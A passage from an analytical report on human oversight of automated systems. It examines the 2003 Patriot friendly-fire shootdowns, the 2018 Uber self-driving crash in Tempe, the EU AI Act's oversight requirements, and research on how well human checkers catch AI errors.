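The vigilance research supports only part of this. People in Mackworth's experiments missed signals, whereas the Patriot crews noticed the signal and believed it. Lapses of attention may explain why the crews didn't know what else was in the sky, but automation bias and the missing data link explain the decision to fire at least as well. Hawley's own team put more weight on "automation misuse", or unwarranted trust, than on inattention.

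Hawley also has a personal stake in the argument. He warned the Army about automatic mode in a 1992 working paper, and he says an Army investigator later told him it had "predicted everything". The laboratory published a version of the paper only in 2005, after the shootdowns, so readers can't easily check how specific the original warning was. Still, the British board and the Defense Science Board also found that the Army had trained crews to trust the system.

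*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have made much difference, because they would have had just as little time and information. That is persuasive for the F/A-18, where the false track looked real to three groups of people. It is less persuasive for the Tornado, where waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown. An experienced crew might have known when it was safe to wait.

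### What the Army repaired and what it left to the crew

Some of the faults were known before the war. The Defense Science Board noted that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, had performed poorly in many training exercises, and it was "puzzled" that nobody had produced a robust fix. *Machine Failing* reports that operational tests had shown that the system could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army did not correct the fault or cover it in operators' training.

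The Army seems to have substituted crews for a repair, since it kept a faulty classifier and relied on people to catch its errors. But crews can hardly make up for a fault if nobody tells them what is broken. There is also no sign that the Army compared the cost of a repair with the cost of better crews. *Machine Failing* puts more blame on the way the military buys software. Contractors settle the design early and soldiers test it late, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalls an early Patriot control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army issued the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

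After 2003, both countries made or planned several fixes to the underlying problems. The British board's reviewer recommended changing the Tornado so the cockpit would show every kind of IFF failure, and checking each aircraft's IFF after take-off. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was carrying out the recommendations. The US military upgraded Patriot's software and displays. The Defense Science Board also wanted a lasting repair to Mode 4, safe return corridors for aircraft and much better links between Patriot and other radars.

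It expected many of those links to come with MEADS, a planned successor that would fully replace Patriot by about 2015. The Pentagon decided in 2011 not to buy MEADS, and the Army pursued a different command system to connect its radars and launchers. As a result, the fix that would have helped an isolated crew most was among the slowest to arrive.

The firing rules changed much faster. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. No Patriot fired again during the invasion. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. Luckily, no more missiles came. The Air Force still held the authority to fire when he wrote in 2017.

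The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, which stops the system from firing until an operator explicitly agrees. *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), also by Hawley, says the control replaced the practice of putting launchers on standby. This was a better safeguard because the system no longer fired when operators did nothing, and nobody had to remember what "ready" would do in automatic mode. But it doesn't help operators tell a real missile from a false one, and an operator who trusts the system will probably agree to fire.

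Training improved less. The Army added situations like those of 2003 and taught crews to question the system's classifications, but did not lengthen the training much. Hawley's team ran a demonstration course with soldiers from a working unit, in which expert instructors used deliberate practice to build judgement. He reports good results but gives no figures. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army did little to adopt the teaching method, which the team considered the important part. The Army also routinely reassigned people from Patriot crews before they became experts.

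In 2011 Hawley quoted the Pentagon's chief weapons tester, who had found that Patriot now required more expertise than the Army's training standard provided. In 2017 he reported that incidents like those of 2003 still happened in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. He doesn't say how often, so it is unclear whether they had become rarer.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

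Hawley's remedy is expertise, and a later experiment gives it some support. In a study published in 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an identification task, with advice from a human or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew most.

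If soldiers behave the same way, a short introduction to AI could make them trust it more without teaching them when to doubt it. But the participants were members of the public, and general knowledge of AI is different from knowledge of one weapon's weaknesses. A Patriot operator would probably gain more from studying 50 of the system's past mistakes than from a course on how AI works.

In 2021 the US National Academies reviewed research on teams of people and AI for the Air Force, and concluded that AI would remain too brittle to work alone in many complex situations and would need careful human management. AI has improved enormously since then, so the review's description of its abilities is mostly out of date. But monitoring is still difficult, because a more reliable system makes fewer mistakes and so gives its operators less practice at catching them.

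How an organisation uses a system also matters. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis combat system and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The Navy's approach was not foolproof either, as the crew of the Aegis ship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

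People also make such mistakes when they are more directly in control. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that a Kuwaiti fighter may have shot down three American jets in March 2026. Toropin's *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East* (2026) reports that an American aircraft brought down a US F-16 on 4 December. All the crew members survived both incidents. Removing Patriot's automation would therefore not have eliminated the risk, and would have left the system much less able to stop a ballistic missile. Hawley himself accepts that a mass missile attack would overwhelm people who tried to control every shot.

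### What a dedicated checker could do in a minute

If the Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado had included a third person whose only job was to doubt the system, that person would have seen the same symbol and the same lack of an IFF reply, with no better information about what was in the sky. The most useful advice this checker could have given would have been to wait.

Whether that is good advice depends on how likely the missile is to be real. Suppose, with invented numbers, that waiting 20 seconds lets the software reclassify 80% of friendly aircraft but raises the chance of a real missile getting through by 20 percentage points. If losing an aircraft and losing the battery are equally bad, the crew should wait unless they are more than 80% sure the missile is real. If losing the battery is three times as bad, they should wait unless they are more than about 57% sure. A checker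 could know these thresholds in advance, but nobody can work them out during the minute.

The checker would have been more useful with a separate source of information. A recent case shows the value and limits of having one. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two US Navy jets in the Red Sea. It hit one, whose crew ejected, and narrowly missed the other. Seck's *Five minutes of chaos* describes the Navy's investigation. The strike group staff's first sign of trouble came when their lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what others had identified as an enemy missile. Somebody then called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer in charge of the watch did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes.

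The lawyer was not assigned to check radar tracks, and the ship fired both missiles within about a minute of the discovery, so even an immediate order might have come too late. But the delay shows that spotting the error isn't enough when the person who spots it can't stop the firing. A checker in a Patriot crew would need the right to pause a launch without persuading anyone first, though a mistaken pause could let a real missile through.

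A checker could have done much more in the days before the Tornado was lost than in that minute. They could have asked why the Mode 1 codes were missing, whether the battery should be operating without its data link, and whether Iraq had any missiles that matched the software's broad criteria. They could also have collected pilots' complaints about radar locks and compared the aircraft's return routes with the positions of the batteries, which the British board said the planners had failed to take into account. None of this required quick reactions, although a checker in one battery would have needed help from headquarters to change the routes or the software.

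The same is true of the F/A-18 shootdown. Between the two shootdowns, crews had more than a week to rehearse the new standby procedure. If a checker had asked them to walk through it in automatic mode, with a false missile on the screen, they might have discovered that switching to "ready" would make the system fire.

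## Uber's test-car operators and the 2018 Tempe crash

Unlike the Patriot crews, who had little information except what was on the system's own screen, the operator of an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, could check the software by looking through the windscreen. On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of these cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. It was the first time a self-driving car had killed a pedestrian.

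The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US federal agency that investigates accidents but does not assign legal blame.

Uber's operators worked almost entirely as embedded checkers, sitting in the car to watch the software and overrule it. They didn't have to persuade anyone, because the software gave up control immediately if an operator braked or turned the wheel. Correct objections were therefore heeded about 100% of the time, and safety depended on whether the operator noticed the danger.

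### From first detection to impact

Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group, had added its own sensors and software to the car, a Volvo XC90. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with Rafaela Vasquez alone at the wheel, and was going about 45 mph, the speed limit. Herzberg was crossing from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and its lidar, which measures distance with laser light, detected her soon afterwards.

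| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path and response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Standing still or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
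| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane; the software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; too late to steer around it, and a one-second delay begins |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | The delay ends; an alert sounds and the software plans a gentle slowdown |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects. It predicted that unknown objects would stay still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. Even a correct classification might not have been enough, because the software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only by tracking someone continuously as a pedestrian.

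Vasquez looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. Her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to prevent the crash. In a test at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car slowly could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet away. The test was easier than the real task because the officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB's estimate also allows for the bend in the road just before the crash site.

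### Why the operator was the last safeguard

Volvo had fitted the car with its own collision warning and automatic braking, but both switched off when Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritize one set of commands over the other. Uber had also said it wanted to reduce "the potential for erratic behavior", according to the NTSB's preliminary findings, quoted by Fortune (2018).

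Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and begun braking at 1.4 seconds. The car would have missed her in 17 versions and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed substantially.

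Uber's software also delayed and limited its own emergency braking. If avoiding a crash required braking harder than about 0.7 g, or more abruptly than a set limit, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator a chance to take over. If permitted braking could still prevent the crash after that, the car braked. If not, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact. Uber's reason was that false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently.

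That explains why the software delayed braking, but not why it gave the operator no warning during that second, and the NTSB records no separate reason. A false beep is much less dangerous than false braking, although frequent false beeps would eventually cause alert fatigue. In this crash, a beep 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have come too late.

The delay itself may have mattered less than it seems. A rough calculation suggests that if the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph, because Uber also limited how quickly the braking force could increase. With the looser limit Uber adopted later, it would have hit her at a little over 20 mph, which is much easier to survive. But the software had already lost more than four seconds by failing to predict her path.

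The third decision was to put one operator in each car instead of two. Until autumn 2017, a second person sat in the passenger seat with a laptop and recorded unusual events. Uber then gave the driver both jobs and fitted a tablet that made recording simpler. Uber told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. General Motors' self-driving company, Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

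The second person might have missed Herzberg too, because their main task was not to watch the road. But Vasquez would have found it much harder to stream a show next to a colleague. Under the new arrangement, operators also had to look away from the road to use the tablet. Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees in 2018, and one engineer said this was like looking at a phone 10 to 15% of the time.

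### How Uber supervised its operators

Vasquez looked down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the crash.

Uber had a camera pointed at the operator, but the NTSB found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed her videos. Supervisors rarely looked at recordings unless someone reported a problem. Even so, they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. It should have taken these cases as a warning that others were doing the same.

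Better supervision need not have taken much time. The Tempe site had 254 operators and 16 supervisors, or about 16 operators per supervisor, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Each supervisor could have watched ten minutes of video per operator every week in less than three hours. An operator who looked down a third of the time would have been easy to notice, though nobody knows whether Vasquez looked down that often on her other trips.

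Uber gave her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It judged her on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, but not on how many of the car's mistakes she noticed.

The self-driving unit had a technical team for system safety but no formal safety plan, operational safety division or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations had those duties but no experience of safety management. The NTSB concluded that the unit had an inadequate safety culture and had not done enough about "automation complacency", the tendency to stop monitoring a system that usually works.

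Arizona's rules also relied heavily on the operator. From 1 March 2018, companies testing cars with nobody inside had to send the state a written statement that, among other things, the cars could stop safely if the system failed. Companies with a person in the car were exempt, so Uber sent no statement. The state had no process for checking the statements it received.

Five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager, warned the unit's leaders by e-mail that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", as Efrati reports in The Information's *How an Uber Whistleblower Tried to Stop Self-Driving Car Disaster*. Miller also complained that Uber kept backup drivers who repeatedly made mistakes, and proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

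Miller was right about the weakest point, but the crash came only five days after the e-mail, too soon to conclude that the company had rejected the advice. The e-mail may also have made the cars sound more dangerous than they were. Uber's records showed 37 crashes and incidents in the previous year and a half, and in 33 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car. Miller may have been counting minor knocks that were not in those records.

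Miller also wrote that operators had to take over every one to three miles, according to Smart Cities Dive. If so, they were catching many errors, which complicates the explanation from vigilance research, since that research is about people watching for rare events. Perhaps operators got used to obvious, mostly harmless mistakes and assumed they would notice a serious one in time. Vasquez had completed the loop 73 times under computer control, and on the last trip she had not needed to take over for 19 minutes.

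### Did Uber choose the operator over a repair?

Uber showed that some repairs were possible by making them within nine months of the crash. It changed its radar frequency so that Volvo's braking could stay on, and worked with Volvo to decide which system's commands took priority. It also changed its software to keep an object's history when the classification changed, and programmed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of the software, the software identified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking in time to avoid her.

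That replay is weaker evidence than it sounds, since Uber ran it and engineers had every reason to make the new software handle this particular crash. But the faults involved a known danger. The software was not designed to expect jaywalkers, although Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. Uber even trained operators for such encounters on a closed course with motorised dummies.

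No one has published how much money or engineers' time the radar and tracking repairs took. The main drawback of emergency braking would have been false alarms. Former employees told Business Insider that the software sometimes misclassified the shadows of tree branches as obstacles, which Uber denied. Sudden stops can cause rear-end crashes, and 25 of the 37 recorded incidents were rear-end crashes into Uber's cars, although the NTSB does not say how many followed hard braking.

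Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software raises 1,000 false emergencies for every real one, and that one false stop in 500 causes a rear-end crash. If operators never notice the real emergencies, automatic braking causes two rear-end crashes for each pedestrian it saves. If operators catch 90% of real emergencies, automatic braking helps in only one in ten and causes 20 rear-end crashes for each extra pedestrian saved. Even that may be worth it, as most rear-end crashes are much less serious than hitting a pedestrian. But the calculation depends on how often operators noticed real emergencies, which Uber does not seem to have measured.

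After Uber removed the one-second delay, it reported no increase in false alarms. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph and had changed many other things, so this doesn't show what would have happened at 45 mph. Driving more slowly was a simple fix. Braking at 0.7 g, a car needs about 29 metres to stop from 45 mph but about 9 metres from 25 mph, plus the distance it covers while the brakes take hold. However, Uber would have gained less experience of faster roads.

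Documents indicate that Uber chose to rely on the operator. In November 2017, several engineers announced by e-mail that they were turning off the car's ability to brake or swerve hard in an emergency. According to Business Insider, they reasoned that such actions were risky if the operator did not take over in time and other drivers were not paying attention, so "it is better to suppress plans with emergency actions". They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking.

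The engineers presented this as a safety decision. Some employees suspected another motive, because two days earlier a product manager had asked for no more than one "bad experience" per ride in a big year-end demonstration. The unit's leaders also wanted to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, with a smooth ride. The timing suggests a link but doesn't prove that the demonstration caused the decision.

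There is good evidence that Uber relied on a person in place of automatic braking, but not that it did so because a person was cheaper than a repair. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had already planned some of the changes it made after the crash. This suggests that the operator was partly a stopgap. Companies test self-driving cars on the road to reveal faults, so a person has to deal with those faults until engineers can fix them. The blogger Brad Templeton argues in 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* that because all prototypes make dangerous mistakes, the fault lay mainly with the safety driver and the procedures for safety drivers, and only secondarily with the software.

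That is a good reason both to expect faults in a test car's software and to invest in its operators. Uber instead cut the crew of each car from two people to one in September and October 2017, then in November gave the remaining person sole responsibility for emergencies. An organisation that deliberately relies on a checker instead of fixing the software would want the checker to be effective. Uber seems to have economised on both, and having an operator in the car let it keep testing on public roads instead of waiting for better software.

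### Who took the blame

The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by methamphetamine, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

Prosecutors brought criminal charges against Vasquez but not Uber. The Yavapai County attorney, who reviewed the company's role, said in March 2019 that there was no basis for criminal liability. In 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, Newsday (2023) reports. Uber settled with Herzberg's daughter and husband.

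Vasquez is an obvious candidate for what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. She was an hourly worker and the only person a court punished for the crash, though executives and engineers had also contributed to it. One Uber employee told Business Insider that people inside the company "were blaming everything on her."

But Vasquez had more control than that term implies, because she could have stopped the car at any moment. She also knew Uber banned phone use at the wheel. She told investigators that she had been looking at the tablet and that her phone was in her purse, but the tablet's data and the streaming records contradicted her account. The case against her is much stronger than the one against the Patriot tactical director, who faced a false missile track that had fooled other crews too.

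Vasquez had much less control over the conditions that made her lapse so dangerous. She did not decide to work alone, to switch off Volvo's automatic braking or to leave the videos unwatched. People are known to be poor at monitoring, so Uber should have expected some of its 254 operators in Tempe to stop paying attention at some point. One can believe that Vasquez deserved punishment and also that the court case left out most of the reasons her mistake killed someone.

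Blaming an operator can also protect a company from having to change, but it did not protect Uber, or not for long. Khosrowshahi told staff that the company was partly at fault, according to Slashdot's *At an All-Hands Meeting, Uber CEO Said The Company Deserves Some Fault*, and Uber changed both the car and the operator's job.

### What Uber changed before testing again

Uber stopped all its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them on 20 December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. It made the software repairs, left Volvo's warning and braking systems on, and let its own software brake hard to reduce the severity of an unavoidable crash.

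Uber put two people back in each car and renamed them "mission specialists". The one in the driver's seat no longer had to record anything and could sit there for only four hours per shift, with a break after two. A new camera system sounded a chime if that person looked away from the road for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Uber also set up a separate safety department, and any employee could now ask the department to suspend testing over a safety concern.

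The chime is probably the most interesting of these changes, because it doesn't depend on the operator's willpower or on a supervisor finding time to watch videos. But it can't detect whether an operator who is facing the road is thinking about it. Because Uber made all the changes at once, on a short, slow route, nobody can say how much each one helped.

### Robotaxis and remote staff

Since then, some companies have taken the operator out of the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, opened its driverless rides in the Phoenix area to the public in October 2020. When a car requests help, for instance with a blocked road, remote staff can advise it, but the software keeps driving. Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, who could tell the car to stop but had no steering wheel. In January 2026 it began offering some rides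 there without that employee.

Companies need evidence that a car will be safe without an operator, and they have to collect much of it while the operator is still preventing crashes. Counting how often operators take over is a poor measure of safety. The NTSB notes that critics of California's requirement to report these takeovers say a company can improve its figures by making the software slower to hand over control. Uber admitted that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", according to Business Insider. If managers reward miles without human help, operators may hesitate to take over when they should.

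A better method is to simulate what would have happened if the operator had not intervened. Waymo did this for its driving around Phoenix and published the results in 2020, counting the simulated collisions alongside the real ones. This method uses the operators' interventions as data, but its accuracy depends on how well the simulation predicts what other road users would have done.

Deaths are too rare for a company to show that its cars are safer than human drivers before it removes the operator. American drivers travel very roughly 100 million miles for each road death, so a company would need about 300 million miles without one to be 95% confident that its cars had a lower death rate. It could compare less serious crashes much sooner, but a direct comparison requires miles driven with no operator in the car.

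Remote staff can help a car that has stopped because it cannot handle a situation, but they are a poor replacement for someone watching the road. Uber's cars could already request remote assistance in 2018. In Tempe nothing triggered a request, because until 1.2 seconds before impact the software had always predicted that the car would miss the object ahead.

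## The human overseers required by the EU AI Act

Arizona let Uber skip a written safety statement because a person was in the car. The European Union's AI Act also relies on people to catch a system's mistakes, but it doesn't accept them as a substitute for a safe system. The Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, a category that covers listed uses, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and AI in some products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

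An overseer under the Act may be a specialist who checks AI inside a working team, but could also be a recruiter or loan officer who uses the system in their normal work.

### What developers and users must do

*Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, is mainly about design. Developers must build high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control.

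The Act sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate, although a false match in those areas can do great harm.

*Article 26* requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The organisation must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the organisation has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must stop using the system and tell the supplier and the authorities.

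The Act requires human oversight in addition to a sound system, not in place of one. Under Article 14, oversight should deal in particular with risks that "persist despite" the Act's other requirements, which include rules on data quality, accuracy and robustness. Article 9 requires developers to fix risks at source first, by removing or reducing them through design as far as technically feasible, and then to control those that remain.

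A developer can still argue that a repair was not feasible, and an outsider may find that hard to dispute. Uber fixed the radar interference in its test cars soon after the Tempe crash, although the problem might have seemed infeasible to repair.

### Later dates and missing guidance

The duties for listed uses were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products a year later. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the first to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028, citing delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

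Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. A developer that sold one unit before then can keep selling identical ones. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

This exemption could lead companies to rely on human checkers instead of repairing their systems. Suppose a company sells a recruitment system in 2027 and later finds that it ranks older applicants too low. Redesigning the system might make it subject to the full set of duties, while asking recruiters to watch for the problem would not. Small repairs shouldn't trigger the duties, and nobody can yet know whether companies will behave this way.

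There is still little official advice on oversight. The European Commission must write guidelines on applying several parts of the Act, including Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has its own guideline on Article 14. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC began drafting a standard that covers human oversight, logging and transparency, but standards for high-risk systems have generally been late.

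The July amendments also weakened a separate duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI well enough, and now have to "take measures to support" that understanding. Article 26 still requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary training.

### What an organisation can decide for itself

Article 26 leaves organisations free to arrange their own staff and resources. It requires overseers to have authority but doesn't set their rank, so a junior employee with permission to override the system might qualify. The safety officers in Huising's study had plenty of this formal authority but didn't always get cooperation.

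The article also does not limit workload. If a bank gave one well-trained overseer 300 loan decisions to review in a seven-and-a-half-hour day, the overseer would have less than 90 seconds for each once breaks were taken out. A regulator might decide that this overseer lacks "the necessary support", but the bank would have no numerical limit to check in advance.

The Act extends EU whistleblower protection against reprisal to people who report breaches of it. Overriding the system is not reporting a breach, so an overseer who does it more often than the manager likes gets no specific protection from a bad appraisal.

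The biggest gap is that neither article requires a test of whether oversight works. A regulator could read the word "effectively" as a demand for evidence, and a developer could provide some by planting wrong outputs and counting how many the overseers catch. But the Act sets no required detection rate or method for measuring it. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that in practice teams "point to an organizational chart" and assume this satisfies Article 26.

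*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) criticised an early draft for putting little emphasis on overseers' responsibilities. The final Act describes the qualities overseers need, but still doesn't specify how closely they should look or what would justify an objection.

### Green's case against requiring oversight

Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, made the best-known argument against laws of this kind in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restricted decisions made by software alone, while others stressed that officials were free to disagree with it. The more demanding ones required that a person's involvement be meaningful.

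Green first argues that people can't do what these policies require. In the research he reviews, people follow bad advice from algorithms and override good advice, and showing them an explanation of the output doesn't reliably help.

His second claim is that an ineffective requirement can do harm. It makes a flawed system look acceptable, because an agency can tell critics that an official always makes the final decision. When the system makes a damaging mistake, the blame shifts from the people who bought and built it to the official who failed to stop it, much as it fell on Uber's operator after the Tempe crash.

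A 2016 Wisconsin Supreme Court decision shows how the reassurance can work. The court allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing, although the company that sold the tool kept its formula secret. One reason was that judges were free to disagree with the score. The court didn't ask for evidence that they could tell when it was wrong.

The second claim, that oversight rules legitimise bad systems, is harder to prove than the first. Proving it would require knowing which systems agencies would have rejected without the rules. Some agencies would probably have bought the same software without assigning anyone to oversee it.

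Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show with evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public could then review the case, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. If a system isn't safe without oversight and nobody can oversee it well enough, Green thinks the agency shouldn't use it, rather than remove people and let the software decide.

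The AI Act meets part of this objection by putting design before oversight, but it does not require the evidence Green wants. His proposal would also be hard for a small town to follow, since it can't easily run an experiment before buying each piece of software, though agencies using the same system could share one. Officials' unaided decisions may also be poor, so requiring evidence only for the new method could keep a worse one in use.

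### What defenders of oversight reply

Some evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging than Green's argument. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a risk score to help decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores for some families. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overruling the recommendation required a supervisor's approval.

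The staff could check the score against information from the call and the family's records. The study covers only one office and doesn't show that children were safer as a result. Still, the staff did detect a real fault, and this literature has fewer such cases than it should.

Another reply is that overseers do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) lists other purposes, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity, or slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. Someone refused a benefit may reasonably want to speak to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. But an overseer who is kind and never notices a mistake would not meet Article 14's stated aim, which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

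Others accept most of Green's evidence and conclude that lawmakers should design the overseer's job better. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives. He proposes safeguards like those democracies use for officials, including group decisions and mandates that expire.

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* sets out four conditions for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions. Article 14 covers the first two quite well but does little to secure the others. A tired overseer lacks self-control, and one whose bonus depends on speed may lack the right intentions.

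Green and the defenders of human oversight disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Green would presumably accept an overseer who had passed a good test, and few defenders would keep one who had repeatedly failed. They differ mainly on what to do before anyone has tested the overseer.

### Do overseers improve decisions?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the meta-analysis mentioned at the start of this report, found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by about 0.23 standard deviations. The combinations did beat people working without AI.

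The average combines tasks where people alone were better than the AI, and adding the AI improved on both, with tasks where the AI was better, and adding a person made the result worse than the AI's own. The studies came out between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved so much since then that it is probably now better than people at many more tasks. Most participants were also making a decision with AI advice, which is not quite the same as checking the AI's work.

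Newer experiments come closer to testing oversight, and several deal with discrimination, one of the main risks the Act is meant to control. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, reports an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some got a system that discriminated and others got one designed to be fair. Participants were about as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one.

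Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) found something similar in *No Thoughts Just AI*. They asked 528 people to choose between job candidates for 16 occupations. Without AI, or with an AI that had no racial preference, people chose equally qualified white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. People who first took a test of unconscious associations chose candidates who went against racial stereotypes 13% more often, which helps but doesn't offset the AI's influence.

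These results cast doubt on Article 14, but the difficulty of the task may explain them as much as the overseers' own failings. Discrimination is often impossible to see in a single case. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men and 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Each rejection may look reasonable, because the employer has to reject somebody. An overseer who reviews one application at a time has almost no chance of noticing the disparity, while a colleague with a table of totals could find it in a minute. For this kind of error, an organisation would do better to give overseers monthly statistics than to tell them to concentrate harder.

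Single errors are easier to see, but people miss many of them too. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people review labels suggested by an AI. Participants who had to correct any error they reported were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Paying people for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than those who liked automation.

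The first of these findings suggests that if overseers must write a two-page justification whenever they reject a loan recommendation, the bank will probably get fewer rejections, including fewer correct ones. Requiring some reason is still sensible, because people can't use a log without reasons to repair the system, but a short note or a choice from a menu might be enough.

The finding about sceptics suggests that organisations could choose overseers partly for their attitude. In other settings, though, sceptics might also reject more correct outputs, so an organisation should test them on both correct and incorrect ones. The participants were doing an online task for a researcher, and professionals with years of experience and a reputation to protect might behave differently, but the German and Italian professionals were not noticeably better at resisting a biased system.

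### When the system is better than its checker

Arithmetic explains part of the pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Suppose a system and a checker each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The checker is right 90% of the time, the two make mistakes independently, and the checker's answer is used whenever they disagree.

| System's accuracy | Errors the checker corrects | Errors the checker introduces | Share of objections that are right |
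|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 98% | 18 | 98 | 16% |

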